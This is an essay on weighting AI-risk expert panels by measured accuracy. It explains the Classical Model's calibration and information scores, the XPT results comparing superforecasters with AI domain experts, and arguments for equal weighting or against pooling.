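# Which AI experts calibration weighting would empower, and whether that is legitimate

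## How a panel of AI experts is weighted by measured accuracy

Expert elicitation is the formal collection of specialists' probability judgments about quantities that existing data and models cannot supply. Analysts define the questions, train the experts to state their beliefs as probabilities, interview them and document the answers. The practice comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it in 1975 and found big differences of opinion among its experts (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Since then, the field has worked on how to check a judgment about something nobody can observe and how to combine judgments that conflict.

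There is no record of catastrophes caused by advanced AI from which to compute a rate, yet regulators increasingly want estimates of the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. The experts who might supply the estimates also disagree widely, with some giving figures many times higher than others.

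Experts' answers can be combined by behavioural or mathematical methods. In a Delphi study, the best-known behavioural method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again over several rounds, in the hope that they will converge. Mathematical methods apply a formula to the individual answers. Analysts can give every expert equal weight or use performance weighting, which sets each expert's weight by their measured accuracy on test questions. On a panel about AI risk, performance weighting would shift influence from some schools of thought to others, and it is unclear whether test scores justify that.

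### The Classical Model, step by step

The most widely used form of performance weighting is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. Analysts have since applied it in volcanology, public health, aeronautics and investment banking. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its distinguishing idea as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, in that data can count against the range an expert states.

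The organisers write two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the study exists to answer. Seed questions come from the experts' field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, while the experts do not. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) rank the possible kinds of seed question. The best are predictions that resolve soon after the elicitation and cover the same subject as the target questions. The last resort is existing data on an adjacent subject. Questions that test memory are no use, because the experts should have to reason under the same sort of uncertainty as in the target questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15.

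For an AI panel, a seed might be the highest score that any system will have reached on a named benchmark by the end of the year. Each expert answers with three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. Suppose she says 40, 60 and 85. Those values cut the scale into four bins: below 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 85, and above 85. If she judges her own uncertainty well, then over many seeds the true answers should fall into the four bins in the proportions

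p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The calibration score measures how well the actual proportions fit these. Colson and Cooke give the intuition with a simpler count. An expert who answers ten questions should expect about one true answer to fall outside her 5%-to-95% ranges. If three do, she may just have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly 7% of the time. If five do, the figure drops to 0.2%, and bad luck becomes hard to believe. The Classical Model applies the same reasoning to all four bins at once. Let N be the number of seeds and s the share of true answers that fell in each bin. The calibration score is then

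C = P( χ²₃ > 2N · Σ s ln(s/p) ),

the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds the quantity on the right, where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin contributes zero. The sum is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, which gives a score of 1. It grows, and the score shrinks towards 0, as the shares drift away from p.

Suppose the true answers to ten seeds fall (0, 5, 5, 0), with none in the outer bins and five in each middle bin. The sum is ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.105. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 2.11, and a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.11 about 55% of the time, so C = 0.55. The expert's ranges caught the truth every time, but this lowers the score because ranges that never miss are slightly too wide. The best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, for one miss at each end.

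These scores are rough because the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten seeds, and Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between two good scores. In their example, two experts give identical outer values on ten seeds, but one expert's middle value also matches the true answer exactly on four of them. Those exact matches shift true answers from one middle bin to the other, so she scores 0.39 and the other expert scores 0.83, even though her best guesses are better. Hanea and Nane consider both well calibrated, but the weights follow the scores, so the other expert would get roughly twice the influence.

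Calibration alone would reward vagueness, since an expert can state very wide ranges for every question and tune them until the bins fill correctly. The Classical Model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. For each question the analyst sets a range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end. If r is the share of that range that each of the expert's four bins occupies, the information score for the question is

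I = Σ p ln(p/r),

and her overall score is the average across the seeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who states 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, and one who states 30, 50 and 70 scores about half as much. Where the answers span more than four orders of magnitude, as answers about AI catastrophe can, analysts usually measure against a range that is flat in the logarithm instead.

The calibration score C is multiplied by the information score I. Calibration affects the product far more, because within one study it can vary over several orders of magnitude, while information typically varies by a factor of about three. An overconfident expert therefore cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

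Analysts then give zero weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, and weight the rest in proportion to their products. The cut-off is meant to make honest answers the best strategy, at least with many seeds. They choose it by trying each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scoring each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the best. Low calibration scores are normal. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical tests.

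Last, the analysts average the experts' distributions for each target question, using the weights:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … ,

where the weights sum to 1. This weighted pool is the study's answer. Cooke calls it a rational consensus, by which he means that the experts commit to the method beforehand and need not agree with the result. (Colson and Cooke find that such pools generally do better than equal weighting on the seeds.)

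Hanea and Nane write that "weight zero does not mean value zero". Experts with no weight still help to set the range for each question, and other experts, they say, have usually contributed the same knowledge already. This is less reassuring for AI. If only one person on a panel expects a sudden jump in capability and she falls below the cut-off, none of the experts who still have weight will contribute her view on the catastrophe question.

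The Classical Model, as practitioners use it, applies to continuous quantities such as a temperature or a sum of money, but whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is a yes-or-no question. Cooke did propose a version for such questions, but Hanea and Nane note that it has few applications, is not implemented in the standard software and needs many more seeds. Organisers could ask instead how many deaths AI will cause by 2100. But an expert who puts extinction at 3% and one who puts it at 0.4% could give the same three values, because in both cases extinction lies beyond the 95% value. Organisers could also compute weights from continuous seeds and apply them to experts' probabilities of extinction. Hanea and Nane advise against this because skill at one kind of judgment need not carry over to another, so seeds should take exactly the same form as the target questions.

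### Four groups with a claim to be heard

The Classical Model assigns weights to individuals. Those weights can favor one school over another only because people with similar methods tend to give similar answers. Four kinds of people can plausibly claim expertise on AI.

Generalist forecasters qualify for the panel by having forecast accurately across many subjects. Those with the best records are called "superforecasters", whom *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes as "highly skilled generalist forecasters". Their records mostly cover geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years, and few of them have trained an AI system.

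Trend extrapolators forecast AI mainly by extending measured trends in the computing power used for training, benchmark scores and the revenue of AI companies. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes data on these trends, is a centre for this work. The method yields dates and quantities but provides little evidence about whether a very capable system would be dangerous, so two extrapolators with the same curve can differ widely about the risk.

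Machine-learning engineers build, train and test AI systems. They know better than anyone what current models get wrong, but they may have no practice in estimating the probability of events outside the laboratory.

Theorists of sudden change are writers on AI risk who expect abrupt jumps in capability or danger that past trends do not show. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known. They often argue that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly.

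These groups overlap. An engineer at an AI company may also plot compute trends, and some theorists of sudden change have technical backgrounds. Generalist forecasters also differ among themselves. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that several forecasters with unusually strong recent results, including the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The reader admitted that these were a handful of cases picked by someone who shares the worry, but they are a reason not to assume that accurate forecasters always give low estimates.

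### What the weights would move

The largest direct comparison between generalist forecasters and specialists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reverses the two figures. Williams's must be correct, because Hadshar's own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction.

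The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or had come top in later short-run tournaments. The institute recruited experts by advertising and by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, so its "domain experts" on AI could include engineers, extrapolators and theorists. The experts were not a representative sample. According to a passage from the full report, quoted by a reader under the announcement, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk.

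Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then worked in teams, argued, and revised their forecasts. The institute awarded prizes for persuasive rationales as well as accuracy. Because it could not wait for the answers to questions resolving after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring for them. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they came.

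These were the final medians. Extinction means AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means it kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

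Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that over four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, neither side materially changed the other's views. A single figure from such a panel therefore has to come from the rule for combining its members' forecasts.

A toy calculation shows how much that rule can change the result. It replaces each group with a single expert who holds the group's median forecast for extinction by 2100. Weighting the two equally gives 1.69%. Weights of nine to one in favour of the superforecaster give 0.64%, and the reverse weights give 2.74%. If the AI expert falls below the cut-off, the result is 0.38%, and if the superforecaster does, it is 3%. A regulator with a tolerance of 1% would reach opposite conclusions depending on who passed the test. Giving each person one vote also weights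 the groups, because the result then depends on how many of each were invited. 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered this question, so the same arithmetic gives about 1.0%.

Hadshar also selects forecasters by reciprocal score in the real data. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 drops from 0.38% among all superforecasters to 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth, and from 3% among all AI experts to 0.24% among their best-scoring fifth. This differs from performance weighting because reciprocal scores measure skill at guessing what other people will say. The superforecasters owed their advantage to guessing each other's answers, and the best fifth of AI experts was only five people. Still, the result shows that selecting by score can produce a subset of specialists who disagree sharply with the rest.

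Experts can now be scored on real outcomes. One aim of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether short-term accuracy is associated with particular long-term forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They cover climate, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, but organisers could draw seed questions from this sort of material.

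### How AI risk studies combine their experts now

No published elicitation of AI risk from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used performance weights. Researchers usually run some form of Delphi and then take a plain average.

The largest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the results are panel means. For 18 of the risks, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no new measures against them. Catastrophic here means, for example, more than a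 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. This threshold is far lower than the XPT's, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not forecasters with a track record and may be less well calibrated than forecasters would be. They wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, and judged that generalist forecasters could not. Their paper also shows how easily a choice of group can go unnoticed. Its introduction gives the XPT's estimate of extinction from AI as roughly 3%, which is the domain experts' median and about eight times the superforecasters' median.

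SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that builds risk models, works on a smaller scale with the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi. Experts estimate alone, discuss, and revise in private, and their estimates are then combined by arithmetic. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which cybersecurity specialists estimated how much a language model of a given ability would help a criminal group create working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance without such help at 25%. For a model able to solve the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark, the specialists' estimates averaged between 40% and 65%, with wide disagreement between individuals. The team reported means after dropping the answers of two people who had misread the question, which also gave those answers a weight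 of zero, but on the organisers' judgment rather than a score.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's fuller method, which comes closer to the Classical Model without adopting it. The experts do simple calibration exercises, but only as training. Superforecasters take part by questioning the specialists' reasoning. When the analysts run their simulation, they draw on each expert with equal probability, which weights the experts equally. Workload may be part of the reason, since one risk model already takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field at risk, and a set of 15 seed questions would add to that.

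Other proposals use related methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a Delphi-based process to bring assessors' estimates closer together. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes panels of language models and lists Cooke's performance weighting among the standard protocols in other high-stakes fields.

Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, leave open which experts to use. The participants thought that human domain experts give the most valid estimates but are scarce, and that good generalist forecasters might partly substitute for them. Jackson and colleagues write that it is an open question whether a superforecaster can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

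## The case for weighting experts by accuracy

In Research Outreach's *Structured expert judgment using the Classical Method* (2021), Roger Cooke compares an expert to a new measuring instrument, such as Galileo's telescope, which people calibrate on things they know before they use it on things they don't.

Logic alone can't settle disagreements between experts. In *Building on Foundations*, an interview by Nane and Hanea (2021), Cooke notes that the standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician L. J. Savage, allows any consistent set of probabilities. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 90% can both meet that standard. Cooke says people who use methods that never check their numbers might as well pick "numbers that make you happy". He wants science to add a stricter requirement that a person's probabilities should have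 done well against facts.

### Agreeing to the rules first

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, distinguish three aims for an expert panel. The first is a census, which represents the spread of opinion in a field. For this aim, they quote US nuclear guidance under which an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 because few colleagues share her view. The second is a political consensus, which gives each interested party equal weight. The third, and Cooke's own aim, is a rational consensus, in which the experts commit to the method in advance and the group then stands by the result.

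For this to count as scientific, Cooke requires the method to meet four conditions:

- Accountability: reviewers can inspect the data and the tools and reproduce the result. (In practice, studies publish the experts' names but do not link them to particular answers.)
- Empirical control: the organisers check the experts' numbers against facts.
- Neutrality: the scoring encourages experts to state what they really believe.
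- Fairness: nobody prejudges an expert before the scores are in.

Anyone who wants to withdraw afterwards has to show that the method violated a necessary condition. Cooke and Goossens accept that people may also withdraw because the result hurts their interests, but they don't count this as rational dissent.

The fairness condition has some appeal for AI. A census would give very little weight to a lone theorist who expects sudden change, however good her record. Under Cooke's rules, she starts on equal terms with everyone else and can earn more influence than the majority. But Cooke describes his four conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so a method could meet them all and still give bad answers. Most of the argument therefore depends on empirical control, and on how good the test is.

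Cooke and Goossens also limit where the method applies. They reserve expert judgment for quantities that nobody can measure directly but that existing theories and measurements bear on, such as toxicity in humans, where tests on other species are relevant. They exclude the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and the inclinations of a god, because there are no experts on the subject. If the organisers can't find seed questions relevant to the target, Cooke and Goossens say that rational consensus is not feasible and that the analyst should settle for one of the other aims. A critic who thinks that no question about benchmarks bears on extinction could therefore use Cooke's own condition to reject performance weighting for AI.

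The scoring does not fully ensure neutrality either. An expert maximises her expected weight by answering the seed questions honestly, but her answer to the target question is not scored, so she could earn a large weight and then distort her estimate of catastrophe. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that such gaming is possible in theory but would be easy to spot, and that in all his applications he had suspected only one expert of letting business interests shape his answers. An AI panel would probably include several people whose employers have a stake in the result.

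### Aspinall's volcanoes and Tetlock's tournament

Much of the method's practical record comes from Willy Aspinall, who brought it to volcanology. It became a key procedure for supporting decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which began in 1995. A volcanologist advising on an evacuation is somewhat like an AI adviser, because the authorities have to act before the scientists agree, although volcanologists have many past eruptions to draw on.

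Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used a similar practice. It won a tournament in forecasting current events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran over several years. The project started with more than 3,000 members of the public and kept selecting by accuracy until it had a small group of "superforecasters". Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, point out that this amounts to giving zero weight to 98% of the participants.

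Cooke counts Tetlock's project as performance weighting, but thinks its method needs too much time and too many people for problems in science and engineering. AI may be a partial exception, since 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over several months. The two traditions also reward different things. Tetlock's team scored probabilities of events that either happened or didn't, and questions about extinction take the same form.

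### Do weighted pools beat plain averages?

Cooke and Goossens say that no theorem guarantees that performance weighting will beat equal weighting, so the case for it has to come from experience. They collected 45 panels, on subjects from crane accidents to option trading. For each panel, they scored the weighted pool, the equally weighted pool and the best single expert on the seed questions, multiplying calibration by information. Equal weighting scored highest in one of the 45 panels.

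Colson and Cooke repeated the comparison with 33 studies that analysts carried out under contract between 2006 and March 2015, for clients that included the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in all but one study, which concerned child health insurance in Nebraska and had only four experts. Its combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting. The best expert's calibration score in a study was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

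These comparisons are partly circular, because the analysts used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge the result. Robert Clemen raised this objection in a 2008 comment on Cooke's method. He proposed leaving out each seed in turn, computing the weights from the rest, and checking how well the weighted pool predicts the missing answer. He tried this on 14 studies, which he had not chosen at random. Performance weighting won in nine, which could easily be chance.

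Cooke accepted Clemen's numbers but argued that the test is biased against weighting. Colson and Cooke explain why with a coin. One expert says it lands heads 80% of the time and the other says 20%. In ten tosses it lands heads five times and tails five times. Both experts fit this record equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives tails a probability of 0.5. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining nine tosses fit the first expert four times better than the second, so the weights become 4/5 and 1/5, and the pool's probability of tails falls to

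(4/5 × 0.2) + (1/5 × 0.8) = 0.32.

The test then scores this pool on the removed tail. Removing a head shifts the pool the other way and lowers its score by the same amount. Over all ten tosses, the pool's likelihood drops to (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of what it was, although neither expert has got worse. This happens because removing a question always favours the experts who did badly on it.

Cooke told Nane and Hanea that this bias is very roughly the gap between Clemen's success rate and the 84% in newer studies. That seems too confident, because Clemen's sample was small and the newer studies were better funded and better run, so some of the gap may not come from his test.

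The newer test uses 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the remaining 20% to judge them. There are 45 ways to split ten seeds like this, and the analysts average the scores over all of them. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the set to 49 studies and found 42 wins, for which the corresponding probability is about two in ten million.

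But the margin shrinks on unseen questions. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio of combined scores fell from 3.4 to about 1.4. Colson and Cooke call this the "out-of-sample penalty", and it comes from the calibration part of the score. Across the 49 studies, the weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out seeds, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted pools. The weighted pools still had higher combined scores overall because they were about twice as informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is roughly the difference between a 90% range of 30 to 70 and one of 40 to 60.

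On new questions, accuracy-weighted pools give much narrower ranges than unweighted pools but are slightly less well calibrated, so the usual summary, that weighting by accuracy gives more accurate results, needs qualifying. The trade is good for someone who must choose the height of a sea wall and can't use a range of five metres, but less obviously so for a regulator who mainly fears missing an unlikely disaster.

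The weighted pools' best guesses also tend to be closer to the truth, although the method doesn't reward this. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts to compare pooled forecasts with a plain average of the experts' medians. The performance-weighted pool's median improved on that average by 65%. But the equally weighted pool's median improved on it by 46%, so most of the gain came from averaging whole distributions, which doesn't require testing the experts.

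Performance weighting does better on average, but not in every case. In a study of surgical procedures, equal weighting did better no matter how the analysts split the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues find that the quality of the best expert matters most. When that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting on unseen seed questions, but otherwise only 1.2 times as high. An AI panel with no well-calibrated experts would gain little from performance weighting.

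The weights can also be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When analysts set the weights using each of the 560 possible combinations of 13 seeds, eight experts received weight at least once. For seven of these eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights. This instability matters more than the average gain on an AI panel, where the person with all the weight might be a superforecaster or a theorist of sudden change.

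Ideally, we would test weighted pools on the target questions, but the answers rarely become available. A study of Dutch commercial property is an exception. The seeds were 16 quarterly indices of office rents, and the targets were rents on an investment firm's own buildings, which the analysts looked up a year later. Over the seeds and the later rents together, Cooke and Goossens give calibration scores of 0.82 for the weighted pool and 0.005 for the equally weighted one. This is encouraging, but the targets closely resembled the seeds.

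### Are the best experts just lucky?

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts really are better than others. Even if all the experts were equally good, someone would come top on ten seed questions by chance. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke devised a test of whether the differences between experts are more than chance, and the 2019 paper applies it to all 49 studies.

To test whether the differences between 15 experts are due to luck, an analyst can randomly shuffle their answers to each seed question. This creates 15 artificial experts, each with a mixture of the real experts' answers. The analyst scores them and repeats the shuffle 1,000 times. If the differences are due to luck, the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one. If some experts are consistently good and others consistently bad, shuffling will spread the bad answers around until almost none of the artificial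 experts score well.

In 42 of the 49 studies (coincidentally the same count as before), the real experts' average calibration score was above the middle of the shuffled results. By luck, this would happen in about 25. In 20 studies the average was above the 95th percentile, compared with the two or three expected by luck. A test that uses each study's exact position among its shuffled results gives a probability of about three in a trillion that luck would produce such a result. Cooke and colleagues still estimate that if we concluded the experts really differed in every study, we would be wrong in about 22% of them, so in a minority of panels the experts may be interchangeable.

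This finding shows only that experts differ consistently on the seeds, not that they differ in general skill. Suppose all the seeds for an AI panel ask about benchmark scores in a year of rapid progress. Someone who always expects rapid progress will do well on every one, and shuffling will show a real difference, but that difference might reverse the next year.

### Bolger and Rowe's challenge

Bolger, Rowe and Cooke debated in the journal *Risk Analysis* whether any of this justifies unequal weights. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) critically evaluated the Classical Model. Cooke (2015), replying under the same title, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), arguing in the subtitle that "only experimental evidence" will determine whether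 differential weighting is useful.

Cooke's complaint has become stronger since that exchange. The results from 33 and then 49 studies, and the shuffling test, all came later. They rebut two objections: that weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights, and that differences between experts are noise.

The database consists of commercial and policy studies, mostly by practitioners of the method, so it does not meet the demand for experiments. An experiment would fix the panels, questions and scoring in advance, and ideally people with no stake in the method would run it. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) lists 33 studies. Aspinall carried out about a third of them, and the research centre where Colson works carried out another third. Outside checks have given mixed results. Lin and Cheng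 used Clemen's test on 28 older studies and found that weighting did clearly better, then used it on 40 and found no significant difference. Cooke replies that their scores bear little resemblance to the published ones and that he could not identify six of their 28 studies. He may well be right about the errors, but his side accepts code as verified only if it matches his own software.

Critics also say that seeds do not represent the target questions, and Nane and Hanea suggested to Cooke that this may be the biggest criticism. He calls it a "bald assumption" and usually replies by asking whether you would give equal weight on the target questions to two experts, one accurate and informative on the seeds and the other wildly overconfident. Most people would not, and his reply does justify a modest preference for the better expert. But the method goes much further. Because calibration scores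 differ by factors of thousands or more, it often gives one person all the weight. Cooke and Goossens wrote that if differences in performance did not last beyond the seeds, this would "cast a long shadow" over weighting by performance. The later data do not settle whether those differences last for targets that nobody will observe for decades.

### Reputation as a guide

Organisers who do not test experts usually choose them by their credentials. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) examined how well that works, using six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as epidemiology, weed ecology and animal health. Participants described their careers to each other, in some workshops for only about a minute, and then privately rated how well everyone in the room, including themselves, would do in a test. Each group then answered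 five to ten factual questions from its own field, discussed them and answered again.

The experts agreed closely about who was good. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, and in every workshop the people with more years of experience got higher ratings. Yet the ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. The correlation between an expert's rating and the size of their errors ran from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that higher-rated experts were closer to the truth, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them.

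That conclusion is a little strong for the data. After discussion, five of the six correlations were negative, as one would expect if reputation predicted accuracy. Groups of 13 to 25 are also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Discussion improved every group's average accuracy, too, without any weights. But reputation was clearly a much worse guide to accuracy than the experts believed.

In Pursuit's *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, Burgman describes an experiment with the US intelligence services in which five groups, working independently, all found that experience, publications and status did not predict how well a person could judge an unknown fact. Slate Star Codex Abridged summarises a study in which academics predicted the results of an experiment on the border of economics and psychology. Those with many publications and citations did no better than those with few.

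### What this would offer an AI panel

Even when nobody tests experts' accuracy, some experts' estimates of AI risk get more weight than others'. The estimates that reach newspapers and legislators tend to come from people who are known for something other than forecasting, such as running an AI company, winning a prize for machine learning or writing a popular book. Funders decide which researchers can spend years on the subject, and employers decide who may speak freely. None of this depends on whether the person has ever made an accurate forecast. Formal panels are more careful but rely on similar signals. Saeri and colleagues, for example, set entry rules based on work experience and research contributions, which are close to the measures that Burgman's team found uninformative.

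A public test of accuracy is attractive because it could give influence to a forecaster with no affiliation and take it from a laboratory head who is always too sure of himself. Experts may object less than expected. Cooke and Goossens report that their experts have overwhelmingly supported being measured, and only one of the 124 people who attended Burgman's workshops refused to let the organisers use their estimates.

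In Cooke's argument, the experts' agreement matters largely because they give it without knowing the result. This condition is harder to meet on AI, because the main groups have published forecasts for years and many of the questions have already resolved. Anyone invited to join a panel can look up which seed questions would favour their side and accept or refuse accordingly. Organisers could restore some of the uncertainty by using only seed questions that resolve after everyone has signed up.

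## The case for equal weights or no combined figure

Even if organisers write fresh seed questions for an AI panel, they will probably have only ten or fifteen. Some critics think that is too few to base weights on and would count every expert equally. Others object to combining the experts' answers at all when the experts disagree about how the world works.

### How much ten seeds can reveal

Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only 80%. Over ten seed questions, the second expert has a 16% chance of missing less often than the first, and a 21% chance of a tie. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, about a hundred times the 15 seeds that Hanea and Nane recommend.

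Ten seed questions are more useful for spotting badly overconfident experts than for ranking the rest. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more out of ten only 1% of the time. So organisers have a decent case for dropping someone who does that badly, but a much weaker one for giving one remaining expert several times the influence of another.

### The forecast combination puzzle

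In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to weight forecasts by their past errors. In practice, simple averages often do as well or better, a result the economists Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews five decades of results and concludes that simple schemes are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. For US presidential elections, Andreas Graefe found that a sophisticated weighting method had 31% more error than the simple average. Researchers were still proposing solutions to the puzzle in 2026 (*The Simulacrum*).

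Estimated weights do sometimes beat equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average. The method with the second-best accuracy in M4 also used estimated weights, but its designers could train it on a huge collection of series, and an AI panel has no comparable data.

A small example shows why estimated weights can lose. Two experts forecast the same quantities without bias, and their errors are unrelated. The first expert's squared error averages 4 and the second's averages 6. The best weight for the first expert is then

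w = 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6,

which gives the combined forecast an average squared error of 2.40. Equal weights give 2.50, which is hardly worse. But the organisers don't know that the best weight is 0.6 and have to estimate it from the seeds. With ten seeds, their estimate is typically off by about 0.15. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the cost of this uncertainty as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Here that is roughly 0.022 × 10 = 0.22, so the error rises to about 2.62, and the organisers would have done better not to test anyone. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that an estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight is. In this example it happens about half the time, and the organisers would need more than twenty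 seeds for the estimated weights to catch up.

Estimated weights do better than equal weights when the experts differ more. If the second expert's squared error averages 16 instead of 6, the combined forecast's average squared error is 5.00 with equal weights and about 3.44 with weights estimated from ten seeds. The example applies only roughly to the Classical Model, which does not choose weights to minimise squared error. But it may explain why performance weighting does well in Cooke's data despite the puzzle. The experts on his panels differ enormously in calibration, whereas economists usually combine models that are all fairly good.

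The usual tests behind the puzzle are also bad at detecting real differences between weightings, as Frazier, Covey and colleagues show in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023). In one simulation, the best weights were 25% and 75%, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the test detected their advantage over equal weights less than half the time. So unequal weights are sometimes better even when the tests find no difference. Frazier and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the weights and the forecasting models together, which isn't possible when the forecasts come from human experts.

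Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, treats equal weights as a reasonable starting point, to be abandoned when there is good knowledge of the domain. *Forecast combinations* favours the simple average when past data are scarce or when the process behind them may change. Both conditions apply to AI, and the panel includes theorists of sudden change because they predict such a break.

### Keith and Morgan against pooling

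Equal weighting still produces a single figure. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* (Keith, 1996) argues that this can be a mistake, because the share of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that the theory is true.

To see how this applies to AI, suppose that progress will be either gradual or sudden, and let q be the probability that it is sudden. Then

P(catastrophe) = (1 − q) × P(catastrophe if gradual) + q × P(catastrophe if sudden).

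Suppose that on a panel of 20, 14 people expect gradual change and put the risk at 0.1%, while six expect sudden change and put it at 20%. A plain average gives 6.1%, which nobody on the panel believes. The average is the same formula with q set at 30%, because six of the 20 seats went to people who expect sudden change. Performance weighting has the same difficulty, since it replaces the share of seats with a share of test scores. That helps only if the two theories predict different answers to the seed questions.

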